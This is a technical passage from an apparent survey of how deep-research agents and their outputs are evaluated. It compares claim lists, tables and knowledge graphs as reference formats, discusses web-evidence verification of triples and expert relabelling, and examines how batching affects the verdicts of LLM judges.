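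Other published scores are hard to compare with these. *FALCA* (2026) reports item F1 only on the English half, where all seven models in the original single-agent tests scored 8 to 15 points higher than on the Chinese half. *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on GPT-5.6-Luna on 100 sampled tasks. One agent that could both search and operate a browser had an item F1 of 66.0, well below Kimi K2.6's score, although GPT-5.6-Luna is the newer model. The choice of tasks and the software around the model could both contribute to the gap.

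### LiveDRBench scores a claim together with its support

Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) define deep research in *Characterizing Deep Research*, the paper that introduces LiveDRBench. They represent the process as a directed acyclic graph, a graph whose arrows never form a loop. The nodes are the user's question, the documents retrieved and the conclusions drawn from them. The arrows are actions, such as sending a query or reasoning over a document. A question counts as deep research if answering it takes many pieces of information (typically 20 or more, from at least 10 searches) and if finding, processing or combining them takes substantial reasoning. They suggest a threshold for reasoning of more than ten minutes of an expert's time.

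Whether a task meets the definition depends on what is already online. Compiling a list of Oscar-winning films adapted from books by women takes a lot of research, unless somebody has already published that exact list.

This graph describes how an agent reaches an answer and isn't a knowledge graph. The reference is a separate list of claims. Each claim can have sub-claims that support it or fill in its details, and those can have their own sub-claims.

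Many of LiveDRBench's 100 tasks reverse an easier question. For example, the question of which properties a paper reports for a material becomes a task that lists the properties and requires the model to find the material and the paper. One such list includes a direct band gap of 3.37 eV and an exciton binding energy of 60 meV. These are textbook values for zinc oxide, so a model might name the material from memory, but finding the right paper without searching is harder. In this task, the material is the claim and the paper's title is the sub-claim.

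The scores for a list of claims are:

```
credit for a claim = agreement with the reference (usually 0 or 1)
                     × score of its sub-claims

precision = total credit / number of claims submitted
recall    = total credit / number of claims in the reference
```

The score of the sub-claims is their own precision or recall, calculated the same way. A claim without sub-claims gets 1 for that factor. Optional weights can make some claims count more.

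Suppose the reference has two datasets, each with a year, a venue and a link as sub-claims. A system submits three datasets and gives all three details for each. The first is entirely right, the second has the right name and year but the wrong venue and link, and the third is wrong. The total credit is 1 + 1/3 = 1.33, so recall is 1.33/2, or 0.67, and precision is 1.33/3, or 0.44. If the second dataset's year had also been wrong, that dataset would have earned nothing, even though its name was right.

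Java and colleagues chose this rule so that a system couldn't score well by remembering answers. They also define a strict version that takes the lowest credit instead of the average, because a user who finds one wrong detail may stop trusting the rest. The drawback is that a correct answer with a wrong source scores the same as a wrong answer, though most users would prefer the correct one.

The main results are F1 scores for three research products as they were in 2025:

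| Task | Number | OpenAI | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a material and its source paper | 17 | 0.314 | 0.150 | 0.022 |
| Find papers that use certain datasets | 19 | 0.721 | 0.186 | 0.316 |
| Identify a dataset | 6 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.400 |
| Identify a dataset and extract findings | 11 | 0.470 | 0.333 | 0.345 |
| Find and compare similar datasets | 3 | 0.585 | 0.311 | 0.338 |
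| Find earlier work on an idea | 17 | 0.539 | 0.419 | 0.082 |
| List everything that meets the criteria | 20 | 0.603 | 0.447 | 0.338 |
| Identify a flight incident | 7 | 0.540 | 0.362 | 0.261 |
| Average, weighted by number of tasks | 100 | 0.550 | 0.331 | 0.236 |

The material tasks show how much the multiplication can lower a score. OpenAI's system had an F1 of 0.735 for the paper titles alone and 0.504 for the materials alone, but 0.314 when it needed both. Its best result was on finding papers by their datasets, where the claims have no sub-claims. The categories therefore differ in how much the formula penalizes an error, as well as in how hard they are to research.

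GPT-4o decides whether a claim agrees with the reference, and manual scoring by the researchers gave similar results. The researchers also read all the tested systems' claims and added the correct ones to the reference, so that correct answers they had overlooked wouldn't count as errors. Claims from systems tested later don't get this review.

The definition can also be used to examine the search itself. In slides from 2026, Java and colleagues report what share of the necessary queries each system sent, where the necessary queries are the smallest set that would uncover the answer. OpenAI's system covered 66.0%, Perplexity's 52.0% and Gemini's 46.8%. DeepResearcher, an open-source system, covered 53.4% with about 10 queries per task, while Gemini sent about 63. Java and colleagues conclude that breadth of search is the bottleneck, but these figures suggest that choosing the right queries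 matters at least as much as sending more.

### The same facts in three formats

The game *Kingdom Come: Deliverance II*, which comes from VibeSearchBench's video game task, and two other games from 2025 make a small example. As a table with the game as its key, the facts look like this:

| Game | Studio | Engine | Engine maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdom Come: Deliverance II | Warhorse Studios | CryEngine | Crytek |
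| Clair Obscur: Expedition 33 | Sandfall Interactive | Unreal Engine 5 | Epic Games |
| Split Fiction | Hazelight Studios | Unreal Engine 5 | Epic Games |

As a claim list, each game is a claim, and the maker of the engine is a sub-claim of the engine:

```
Kingdom Come: Deliverance II
  - studio: Warhorse Studios
  - engine: CryEngine
      - maker: Crytek
Clair Obscur: Expedition 33
  - studio: Sandfall Interactive
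  - engine: Unreal Engine 5
      - maker: Epic Games
Split Fiction
  - studio: Hazelight Studios
  - engine: Unreal Engine 5
      - maker: Epic Games
```

The graph follows VibeSearchBench in attaching the engine to the studio:

```
(Kingdom Come: Deliverance II, developed by, Warhorse Studios)
(Clair Obscur: Expedition 33, developed by, Sandfall Interactive)
(Split Fiction, developed by, Hazelight Studios)
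(Warhorse Studios, uses engine, CryEngine)
(Sandfall Interactive, uses engine, Unreal Engine 5)
(Hazelight Studios, uses engine, Unreal Engine 5)
(CryEngine, made by, Crytek)
(Unreal Engine 5, made by, Epic Games)
```

Five imperfect answers would have the following recall, using WideSearch's rules for the table, LiveDRBench's standard formula for the list and a strict judge for the graph:

| What the agent reports | Table, cells | Table, rows | Claim list | Graph |
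|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studios, engines and makers, but no games | 0% | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| The three games and nothing else | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything, but the first *Kingdom Come* instead of the second | 67% | 67% | 67% | 88% |
| Everything, but the wrong maker for Unreal Engine 5 | 83% | 33% | 67% | 88% |
| Games, engines and makers, but no studios | 75% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The table and the claim list both have a main item, the game, and an agent gets credit for any other fact only if it names the game that the fact belongs to. This is reasonable if the user asked for games. But if the user wanted to know how studios choose their engines, an agent that answered well without naming a game would get no credit. The graph has no main item, so each triple can earn credit separately.

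The graph also stores the maker of Unreal Engine 5 once, so a mistake about it makes one triple wrong. The table and the list repeat the fact for every game that uses the engine, so the same mistake counts twice.

But grading with the graph doesn't always give more credit. In the last row, the agent correctly names each game's engine but gets no credit, because the reference connects engines to studios. Whoever built the graph could have connected them to games instead, which would have changed the score.

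The table has no place for a fact outside its columns, or for a studio without a game in the list. The claim list can give more details for one game than for another, but each detail belongs under a single claim, so only the repeated engine name connects the two games that share an engine. A graph connects those games, but it may not show which facts belong together. For example, Hazelight made its earlier game *It Takes Two* with Unreal Engine 4. If the graph also contained that game and that engine, it would link the studio to two games and two engines without showing which engine was used for which game, whereas a table would list each game and its engine in the same row.

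### What the graph asks of the judge

Once the rows are aligned, the judge's task in WideSearch is easy. It compares two short texts using a criterion for the column and answers 0 or 1. The concert table has 2,665 cells, of which simple rules grade 1,599. The judge grades the other 1,066, each of which can match only one cell in the other table.

A graph doesn't provide these pairs. If an agent submits 300 triples for an average VibeSearchBench task, there are about 89,000 possible pairs of predicted and reference triples, before counting joint coverage. The judge also has to interpret relation names that the agent made up.

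In the answer without studios, for example, a judge that knows who developed the three games could fill in the missing studios and accept all three engine triples, raising recall from 25% to 63%. VibeSearchBench's rules forbid this, but a judge may do it anyway. In the table, the same answer gets 75% of the cells, and the judge has much less room to change that score. The main risk is that the model aligns the keys incorrectly. If it treated the first *Kingdom Come* as the second, the whole row would count as correct, since both games have the same studio and engine.

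Wong and colleagues compared their automatic grading with that of human experts on 200 answers and found 97.8% to 98.3% agreement, depending on which of four models was the judge. These figures cover the whole procedure, including the many cells graded by simple rules. They had also revised any task on which human and automatic scores agreed less than 95%, so the high agreement on those same tasks partly reflects how they built the benchmark. This agreement doesn't show that the same judges would do as well on a graph.

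GISA, a benchmark that *SearchOS-V1* also uses, has stricter answer formats. The answer to each of its 373 questions is a single item, a set, a list or a table, so the scoring is deterministic.

Whether a graph is worth the extra difficulty depends on the subject. VibeSearchBench's game task has about 16 triples per relation name, and most of it would fit in a few tables. The calculus task has only about three triples per relation name, so a table with a column for every relation would be almost empty, and a graph fits much better.

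## Checking triples against web evidence when the reference is incomplete or wrong

A reference graph can show that a triple matches nothing the experts wrote down, but it can't show whether the triple is true. In the calculus example, the agent's precision was only 50%, although all eight of its triples were true.

The alternative is to check each triple against written sources. The agent's precision would then probably be 100%. It would stay at 100% even if the agent added the eight birth and death years that nobody asked for, so a benchmark meant to measure relevance as well as truth still needs the reference.

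### Entailed, contradicted or left open

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) introduces BeQu, a benchmark that checks triples against text. Each tested model receives the name of an entity, such as a person, a building or a railway line, and lists as triples all the facts about it that it can generate from memory. The same check would work on the predicted graph of a web-search agent.

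BeQu has 10,000 entities from randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. In March 2026, Giordano and Razniewski collected each entity's article and up to 20 web pages, and split the texts into passages of at most 500 characters, about 464 per entity. Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, then extracted about 110 reference triples per entity from the Wikipedia article and the search engine's snippets.

The judge is Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google. It has two tasks:

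- To measure precision, the judge receives one of the tested model's triples and the ten passages that a search program ranks as most relevant to it. It decides whether the passages entail the triple (the triple follows from them), contradict it or leave it open. If the passages conflict with one another, it has to leave the triple open.
- To measure recall, the judge receives one reference triple and the complete list of triples that the tested model wrote about the entity. It decides whether the list entails the reference triple, contradicts it or leaves it open.

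Only "entailed" counts towards either score, but the other two verdicts give more information than "not covered". In the calculus example, VibeSearchBench's judge marks the reference triple that wrongly dates the publication of Newton's *Method of Fluxions* to 1671 as not covered. BeQu's judge would find that the agent's list, which gives 1736, contradicts it. The agent would still lose recall, but the contradiction would show that either the agent or the reference is wrong, and somebody could find out which.

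### What BeQu found

Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models in September and October 2026 on a sample of 500 entities. In each of five runs, the judge checked 1,000 triples per model for precision and 1,000 for recall. These are five of the models, with all figures in percent:

| Model | Entailed (precision) | Left open | Contradicted | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 27.2 | 8.8 | 34.9 | 45.2 |
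| GPT-5.4 | 84.4 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 26.4 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1 | 30.5 | 14.4 | 24.6 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6 | 54.3 | 18.1 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the best F1 of all 20 models because it found the most reference facts. Its precision is 20 points below GPT-5.4's, but the share of its triples that the passages contradict is only 2 points higher. Nearly all of the precision gap comes from triples that the passages neither support nor contradict. The two models are about equally accurate if most of those triples are true, but if most are false, Gemini makes up about a quarter of what it writes.

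A triple with an open verdict can still be made up. Giordano and Razniewski also asked three models about 100 things that don't exist, such as an underground railway in Dresden. GPT-5.4 wrote triples for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. Few sources would contradict a detail about a nonexistent railway, so a judge that relied on passages would probably leave many of these triples open.

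In another experiment, GPT-5.4 had to use a fixed list of relation names from Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for web data. Its precision rose from 71% to 84%, but its recall fell from about 25% to 12%. A fixed schema would make matching easier for the judge than a schema-free graph does, but the model would leave out about half of the reference facts it would otherwise give.

### How often the judge misses a true fact

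To test the precision judge, Giordano and Razniewski gave it the reference triples themselves, as if a model had written them. It accepted 91.5% of those from Wikipedia but only 56.2% of those from web snippets. They also made false triples by replacing the tail of each Wikipedia triple with the tail of another entity's triple with the same relation, and the judge accepted only 2.2% of these. The judge therefore seldom accepts a false triple but fails to accept a fair number of true ones. GPT-5 Nano's precision of 92.8% is slightly above the 91.5% acceptance rate for Wikipedia triples, so differences between models near the top of the scale may not mean much.

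Some of the misses come from the search program, which doesn't always put the right passage among the ten. Others come from a strict judge. One model wrote that Derozio Memorial College is in Rajarhat. The passages said only that the college is in Kolkata, and the judge left the triple open, although Rajarhat is a locality of Kolkata. (A college in Kolkata could be in some other locality, so the judge had a point.)

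The web triples had a lower acceptance rate partly because many were noisy or off-topic. This is a bigger problem for recall, because about 94 of the 110 reference triples per entity come from web snippets, and a model loses recall for each one it omits, even if it is irrelevant. Unlike its precision, BeQu's recall still depends on a list of correct facts, and a program made that list.

In a small check, people reviewed 100 triples for precision and 100 for recall. They agreed with the judge on 84% of the precision verdicts and 75% of the recall verdicts.

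### Judges that search the web

BeQu's judge can use only the pages collected in advance. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) uses a judge that searches the web for each triple. The knowledge base it checks, GPTKB 2.0, has 38.4 million triples that GPT-5.1 wrote from memory. In a sample of 1,000 of its entities, 36.8% had no entry in Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, so an existing reference graph would have been little help in checking them.

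The judge receives a triple and a one-sentence description of its head, searches for evidence and then chooses one of four labels. "True" means that web sources directly support the triple, and "plausible" that they are consistent with it but don't state it. "Implausible" means that the triple is inconsistent with the sources, and "false" that they contradict it. One of the researchers labelled a smaller sample by hand:

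| Who judged | Triples | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching judge | 1,000 | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Person | 200 | 94.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The totals are close, which suggests that the judge's estimate for the whole knowledge base is about right. But the table compares only totals from two samples, so it doesn't show whether the judge and the person would agree on individual triples. The judge could wrongly reject some true triples and accept about as many false ones while barely changing its total. A second researcher also labelled 100 of the 200 triples and disagreed with the first on 10 of them.

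The descriptions help because names are often ambiguous. GPTKB 2.0 has 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", and a judge given only the name can't determine which university to search for. But GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions as well as the triples, so a mistake in a description could lead the judge to confirm an incorrect triple. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

They also compared three judges on what they call the bare task, which apparently omits the descriptions. Llama 4 Scout searched with fixed templates filled in from the triple, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their own queries.

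| Label | Llama 4 Scout, fixed queries | Claude Opus 4.7, own queries | Gemini 2.5 Pro, own queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 79.9% | 76.2% | 83.9% |
| Plausible | 0% | 19.2% | 11.7% |
| False | 19.9% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to be able to write its own queries. That may be right, but Llama may instead have treated missing evidence as disproof. In the table, Llama confirmed slightly more triples than Claude did, so its searches can't have been much worse at finding support. Claude labelled most of the remaining triples plausible, while Llama never used that label and called nearly all of them false. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes the same kind of failure, in which a judge has the relevant evidence but answers "false" because the wording doesn't match exactly.

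The comparison changed both the model and the queries, so it can't separate the two explanations. Giving Claude the fixed queries, or letting Llama write its own, would separate them. Whatever the explanation, a benchmark that counted "false" labels as the agent's errors would report an error rate of 20% with one judge and under 2% with the others.

*AgentKGV* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence for the value of flexible queries because it kept the model fixed. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, judged whether triples were true. Heo, Lee and colleagues made the false triples hard to spot by replacing each tail with the most similar one that had appeared with the same relation. Their system can answer from memory or search, and it rewrites its query when the results don't help. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false triples.

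| Method | Macro-F1 | Searches per triple |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 65.6 | 0 |
| One search | 77.7 | 1.00 |
| AgentKGV before training | 83.2 | 1.82 |
| IRCoT, an older method that alternates reasoning and searching | 83.4 | 5.39 |
| AgentKGV after training | 87.1 | 1.63 |

Rewriting queries raises the score of a single search by 5.5 points, although the choice to skip searching may account for part of the gain. IRCoT scores about the same as the untrained system but needs three times as many searches. On a second set of 451 triples, from a Korean company's knowledge graph, a single search lowered the model's macro-F1 to 39.2, from 48.3 when it answered from memory. The untrained system scored 54.1.

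*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) also found that searching doesn't always help. Retrieved evidence improved verdicts on triples inconsistently and cost more, and combining several models' verdicts didn't reliably beat using a single model.

### Experts' first labels in DeepFact

One way to settle doubtful cases is to ask an expert. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers, a different group from the one behind DRBench Pro, asked PhD students who had published in their fields to check sentences from AI-written research reports. The reports answered questions the students had posed, and each student chose the reports they felt most confident about checking.

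The sentences included 143 with known answers, and the experts had to do well on these to receive full pay. The researchers had inserted an error in 120 of them. One altered sentence swapped the findings of two studies. Another changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300.

The experts labelled 60.8% of the 143 sentences correctly. Since 84% of the sentences were false, most of the experts' mistakes must have been false sentences that they accepted. The 60.8% figure is a poor estimate of their accuracy on ordinary claims, because only 27% of the test sentences without inserted errors were unsupported, and a reader who tends to trust the text would do better on those. Still, the result shows that experts often miss small errors in long technical reports, even in their own specialities.

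The experts then revised their labels in three rounds. In each round, an AI fact-checker searched the literature and gave a verdict with its reasons. When the verdict disagreed with the current label, the expert compared the evidence for each and changed the label only if the fact-checker's evidence was better. Accuracy on the known answers rose to 80.4% after the first round, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The fact-checkers also became stronger from round to round.

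The first round shows where the improvement came from:

| Expert's first label | Fact-checker | Expert's revised label | Share of the known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

The fact-checker alone was right about 73% of the time, so the expert and the fact-checker did better together than separately. According to Amazon Science's account of the project, an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases instead of finding all the evidence. Looking at each sentence again without better evidence doesn't seem to have helped the experts, because none of them corrected a mistaken label when the fact-checker was wrong too.

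The same row of the table shows the method's weakness. Revision starts only when the expert and the fact-checker disagree, so an error they share can survive until a better fact-checker replaces the current one.

Older benchmarks have similar problems. The DeepFact fact-checker's verdicts differed from 29 of 188 labels in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with evidence from paper abstracts. In 12 of those cases, SciFact's own evidence didn't support its label. For example, one claim that SciFact labels true is that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reports this only for common variants, and a rare mutation in the gene appears to raise the risk. The researchers reviewed only the disagreements, so they didn't look for wrong labels that matched the fact-checker's verdicts. Their review could therefore raise the fact-checker's estimated accuracy but not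 lower it.

### Treating a reference graph as revisable

VibeSearchBench's experts wrote down facts rather than looking for planted errors, so there is no reason to think that 39% of their triples are wrong. But a graph with hundreds of triples will usually contain some mistakes, and will certainly leave out true facts. The DeepFact results suggest that experts reviewing specific objections would catch many errors they missed the first time.

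An objection to a reference graph could be a predicted triple that contradicts a reference triple, or one that web sources support but the reference lacks. Resolving a contradiction only requires deciding which triple is true, but adding a missing triple also requires deciding whether the fact belongs in the answer, which no web search can settle. Someone would have to reject the birth years, for instance, even though they are true.

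Because the objections that prompt revisions come from the systems under test, the reference could come to resemble what those systems tend to find. That would put a new system that tends to find different things at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues plan a new expert review whenever AI auditors' changes affect more than 5% of the labels. They also number each version of the benchmark, because scores from different versions aren't comparable unless somebody regrades the old answers.

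### Search costs, changing pages and missing evidence

If an agent submits 300 triples for each of VibeSearchBench's 200 tasks, there are 60,000 triples to check. The trained AgentKGV system averages 1.63 searches per triple, so checking them all would take about 98,000 searches. Giordano and Razniewski paid $55 for the searches behind roughly 11,000 entities, or about half a cent per entity. At that price per search, the searches might cost around $500. Reading the results carefully costs far more. The DeepFact fact-checker reads whole documents and costs $1.16 per sentence with GPT-4.1. At that price per triple, checking all 60,000 would cost about $70,000. Most triples are simpler than a sentence from a research report, so the real figure should be lower.

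Estimating precision doesn't require checking every triple. A random sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about three percentage points and would cost $1,160 at the same rate. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello use cheap model verdicts only to guide which triples are checked, so the estimate doesn't depend on those verdicts being correct.

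Expert time is harder to reduce. DeepFact has 944 sentences and took more than 400 hours of expert work. On its test set, the first labelling took about two thirds of the experts' time, and the three rounds of revision took the rest.

Web evidence also changes. The game task's reference includes prices, and a judge that searches during a sale might reject a correct price. Scientific answers change more slowly. SciFact includes a claim that ADHD drugs don't raise the risk of serious heart problems in young and middle-aged adults, which a 2011 study supported. A 2024 study with a longer follow-up found a modest increase in heart disease. A fixed collection like BeQu's gives every model the same evidence, and Giordano and Razniewski estimate that facts about only 25% of their entities are likely to change soon. But a true fact from after March 2026 may look unsupported.

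A judge that reads only search snippets to save money may reach outdated verdicts. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models that answer questions using a search engine. When the models read only the snippets in the search results, 6.4% of their answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it.

The hardest problem is evidence that the judge never receives. BeQu's 20 web documents per entity contain only about 55% of the information in 50 documents, so a fact missing from the collection may still be easy to find elsewhere. More searching solves only part of this problem. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced a fact-checker's errors to their source. In one setting, 37 errors occurred when the evidence was missing from the collection, 28 when the search failed to find it, and the remaining 20 when the search had found all of it. In an easier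 setting, where one search nearly always found the evidence, 56 of 62 errors occurred when the judge had all the evidence.

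## Judging many triples in one call

Matching a predicted graph to a reference graph needs no web searches, but it can take many judgments. The average VibeSearchBench task has 298 reference triples, so if an agent submits 400 triples, there are 298 × 400 = 119,200 possible pairs.

### From pairs to batches

Sun and colleagues avoid most of these comparisons by having a program pair triples one-to-one by spelling, and their judge checks only those pairs. Here that would be at most 298 pairs. If the program misses a correct match, the judge never checks it. For example, (Method of Indivisibles, introduced by, Cavalieri) means the same as (Bonaventura Cavalieri, proposed, Method of Indivisibles), but the two are spelled so differently that the program could easily pair each with something else.

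*VibeSearchBench* also needs 298 judgments, one for each reference triple, but each judgment requires the whole predicted graph as input. If the judge handles one reference triple per call, it processes the same graph 298 times. Batching several triples into each call avoids most of this repetition.

The following figures are only an illustration. They assume 20 tokens per triple and leave out the instructions and the judge's answers.

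| Method | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible pair, one per call | 119,200 | 4.8 million |
| Pairs chosen by a program, one per call | 298 | 12,000 |
| One reference triple and the whole predicted graph | 298 | 2.4 million |
| 30 reference triples and the whole predicted graph | 10 | 86,000 |
| All reference triples and the whole predicted graph | 1 | 14,000 |

Instructions make the first method much worse. If they took 500 tokens, repeating them for every pair would add 60 million.

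Judging triples in batches of 30 reduces the number of tokens the judge reads by 96% compared with judging them one at a time. VibeSearchBench's main results cover 8,400 predicted graphs (200 tasks × 7 models × 2 frameworks × 3 runs). At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the reading for all of these graphs would cost about $20,000 with single judgments and $720 with batches. The experts' work on the whole dataset cost about $60,000, so single judgments would be expensive but possible.

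### Merging the batches

For each batch, the judge returns the covered reference triples and the predicted triples that support them. The covered counts can be added across batches because each reference triple is in exactly one batch. Adding the supporting counts could count a predicted triple more than once, since it may support reference triples in several batches.

Suppose there are six reference triples in two batches, and eight predicted triples numbered p1 to p8:

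| Batch | Covered | Supporting triples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 3 | p1, p2, p3 |
| B | 2 of 3 | p3, p4 |

Recall is (2 + 2)/6, or 0.67. The union of the two lists of supporting triples is p1, p2, p3 and p4, so precision is 4/8, or 0.50. Adding the lengths of the lists would count p3 twice and give 5/8. With many batches, this double counting could push precision above 1.

Taking the union can correct the judge's omissions but not its wrong listings. If the judge forgets to list p3 in batch A, batch B may still supply it. If it wrongly lists p7 in any batch, p7 counts as supporting. One wrong listing for every 25 reference triples would add up to about 12 wrong listings in an average graph. With 400 predicted triples, this could raise precision by up to 3 points.

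### Does a verdict depend on its neighbours?

Merged batches give the same score as single judgments only if the verdict on each triple doesn't depend on the other triples in its batch. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) calls this property separability. An ordinary language model doesn't guarantee it, because when the model generates its verdict on the twelfth triple, its context already contains the whole batch and the eleven earlier verdicts.

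When the reference is a graph, a judge that sees several triples together could use one to wrongly mark another as covered. Suppose an agent's graph includes the fact that *Kingdom Come: Deliverance II* runs on CryEngine V but doesn't name the studio. One reference triple in the batch gives Warhorse as the developer, and the next gives CryEngine V as an engine Warhorse uses. The judge should mark both as not covered, but it could combine the first triple with the agent's fact about the game to derive the second. If it saw the second triple alone, it could make this mistake only by using its own knowledge of the game.

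Cheng, Kasai and Yu introduced batch prompting in 2023 as a way to save tokens. Most later studies tested whether it lowers accuracy. In one of these, Pipal and colleagues (2026) found that batches of 25 to 100 items reduced token costs by more than 80% and accuracy by less than two points.

Xie and Alanwar asked instead whether individual verdicts change. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 items for each of three tasks: rating the harm in social media comments, grading short student answers against a reference answer, and guessing the star ratings of reviews. Each model judged every item alone and also in batches of 25, using three different random divisions of the items.

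In judging harm and grading short answers, regrouping the items into different batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4%. For example, one student wrote that "his optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which matches the reference answer apart from the pronouns. Qwen3-4B graded this answer correct when it was judged alone, partially correct in two batches and correct in a third, with high confidence each time.

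Short-answer grading is the task most like matching triples. These are the results for four of the five models:

| Model | Marked correct, alone | Marked correct, in batches | Decisions changed by new batches | AUROC, alone | AUROC, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43% | 34% | 12.9% | 0.796 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-4 | 46% | 48% | 10.7% | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| GLM-4 | 47% | 41% | 15.6% | 0.803 | 0.779 |
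| Granite | 61% | 59% | 21.7% | 0.717 | 0.686 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good answer gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. Batching barely changes AUROC because it raises some grades and lowers others. The share of answers marked correct can change much more. For Qwen3-4B, it fell by 9 points while AUROC rose slightly. Triple recall is the same kind of share, so a judge could pass an accuracy test and still produce a recall several points too low or too high.

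Decisions about whether a review gave at least four stars were much more stable, with only 2.9% to 3.9% changing. This task was easy for the models, and decisions on clear cases rarely change. Many triples are also clear, such as the price of a game, but a judge could reasonably accept or reject one like the third-party licence for CryEngine. Larger models were also somewhat more stable. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on harm and short answers. VibeSearchBench and DRBench Pro use even larger judges, so the figures for small models may overstate the problem there.

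### Why verdicts change, and why voting helps so little

Most of the effect came from the order of the other items and the item's own position in the list. The choice of items in the batch accounted for 11% to 22% of the variation between batches. When the other items changed order, the judge changed 4% of its decisions on items in first position, compared with 10% to 12% elsewhere.

To test how neighbours affect a verdict, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it gave one and edited the preceding text. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of the decisions, and replacing the neighbours' texts while keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%. The model's earlier verdicts therefore affect its later ones about as much as the neighbours' texts do.

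Their statistical model explains how so many decisions can change while accuracy hardly does. It assumes that the judge gives each item a hidden score and accepts it above some threshold. If the batch contributes a share D of the total variance in these scores, and the judge accepts about half of all items, then:

```
share of decisions that differ between two batches = arccos(1 − D) / π

D = 0.01  →   4.5%
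D = 0.10  →  14.4%
```

For small D, the share of changed decisions grows with the square root of D. Ten times the variance therefore causes only about three times as many changes, and cutting the variance to a tenth removes only about two thirds of them.

The obvious remedies therefore help only partly. Smaller batches reduce the disagreement a little. With 5 items per batch, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those made on single items, compared with 12% to 23% with 50 items per batch. A majority vote over nine different orders of the same batch takes nine times as many calls and still leaves more than half of the changes in decisions between batches. Even a majority vote over 15 completely different batches disagreed with single-item judgments on 8% to 18% of items.

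Single judgments aren't always more accurate than batched ones, though. When a single judgment disagreed with the majority of 15 batches, the majority matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

Random changes in verdicts mostly average out in a benchmark's overall score. If a triple has probability p of being judged covered in a random batch, two batches disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). If 15% of verdicts change between batches, independently of one another, recall on one task with 298 triples typically varies by about 1.6 points, and average recall over 200 tasks varies by about 0.1 points. A shift in one direction, like Qwen3-4B's 9 points, doesn't average out.

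### Strict and lenient batches

Commercial models show batch effects too. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept or reject the same 30 research proposals 200 times, in a new order each time.

Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% that came right after an acceptance. All three judges showed this pattern. For Claude, an acceptance still had an effect three proposals later.

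The judges were also stricter in some batches than in others, although every batch contained the same 30 proposals. The variation was largest for GPT-5.4-mini. In the fitted model, a proposal with a 50% chance of being accepted in an average batch would have about a 25% chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter and about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. These shifts push all the verdicts in a batch in the same direction, so they affect recall more than the same number of independent changes would.

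Both effects may be weaker for triples than for research proposals, because triples have a firmer standard and people also judge proposals against one another. But if accepting triples makes a judge stricter, the judge would be a little harsher on borderline triples from an agent that covers much of a graph than on those from an agent that covers little. The gap between the two agents would then look smaller than it is.

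Li and Ding prove that shuffling and averaging can find the best single item, provided its lead is large enough. Comparing the averages of two groups is less reliable. Batch effects change a borderline item's chances more than a clear item's, so they can affect two groups by different amounts, and running more batches doesn't correct this. Two agents' recall scores are also averages over many items, some clear and some borderline. To correct for these uneven effects, Li and Ding estimate the effects of order and batch in a statistical model and compare the groups within it.

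### Many criteria for one report

In DRBench Pro, the judge checks many rubrics against one report. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with answers to medical and scientific questions. Two judges checked each answer against its criteria, either one per call or all in a single call.

Judges were less accurate in seven of eight settings when they checked many criteria in a single call. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, accepted more criteria at every position in the list, with the largest increases near the beginning and in the middle. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Accuracy was measured against a majority vote of three stronger models rather than human labels, so part of the difference could reflect how those models tend to judge.

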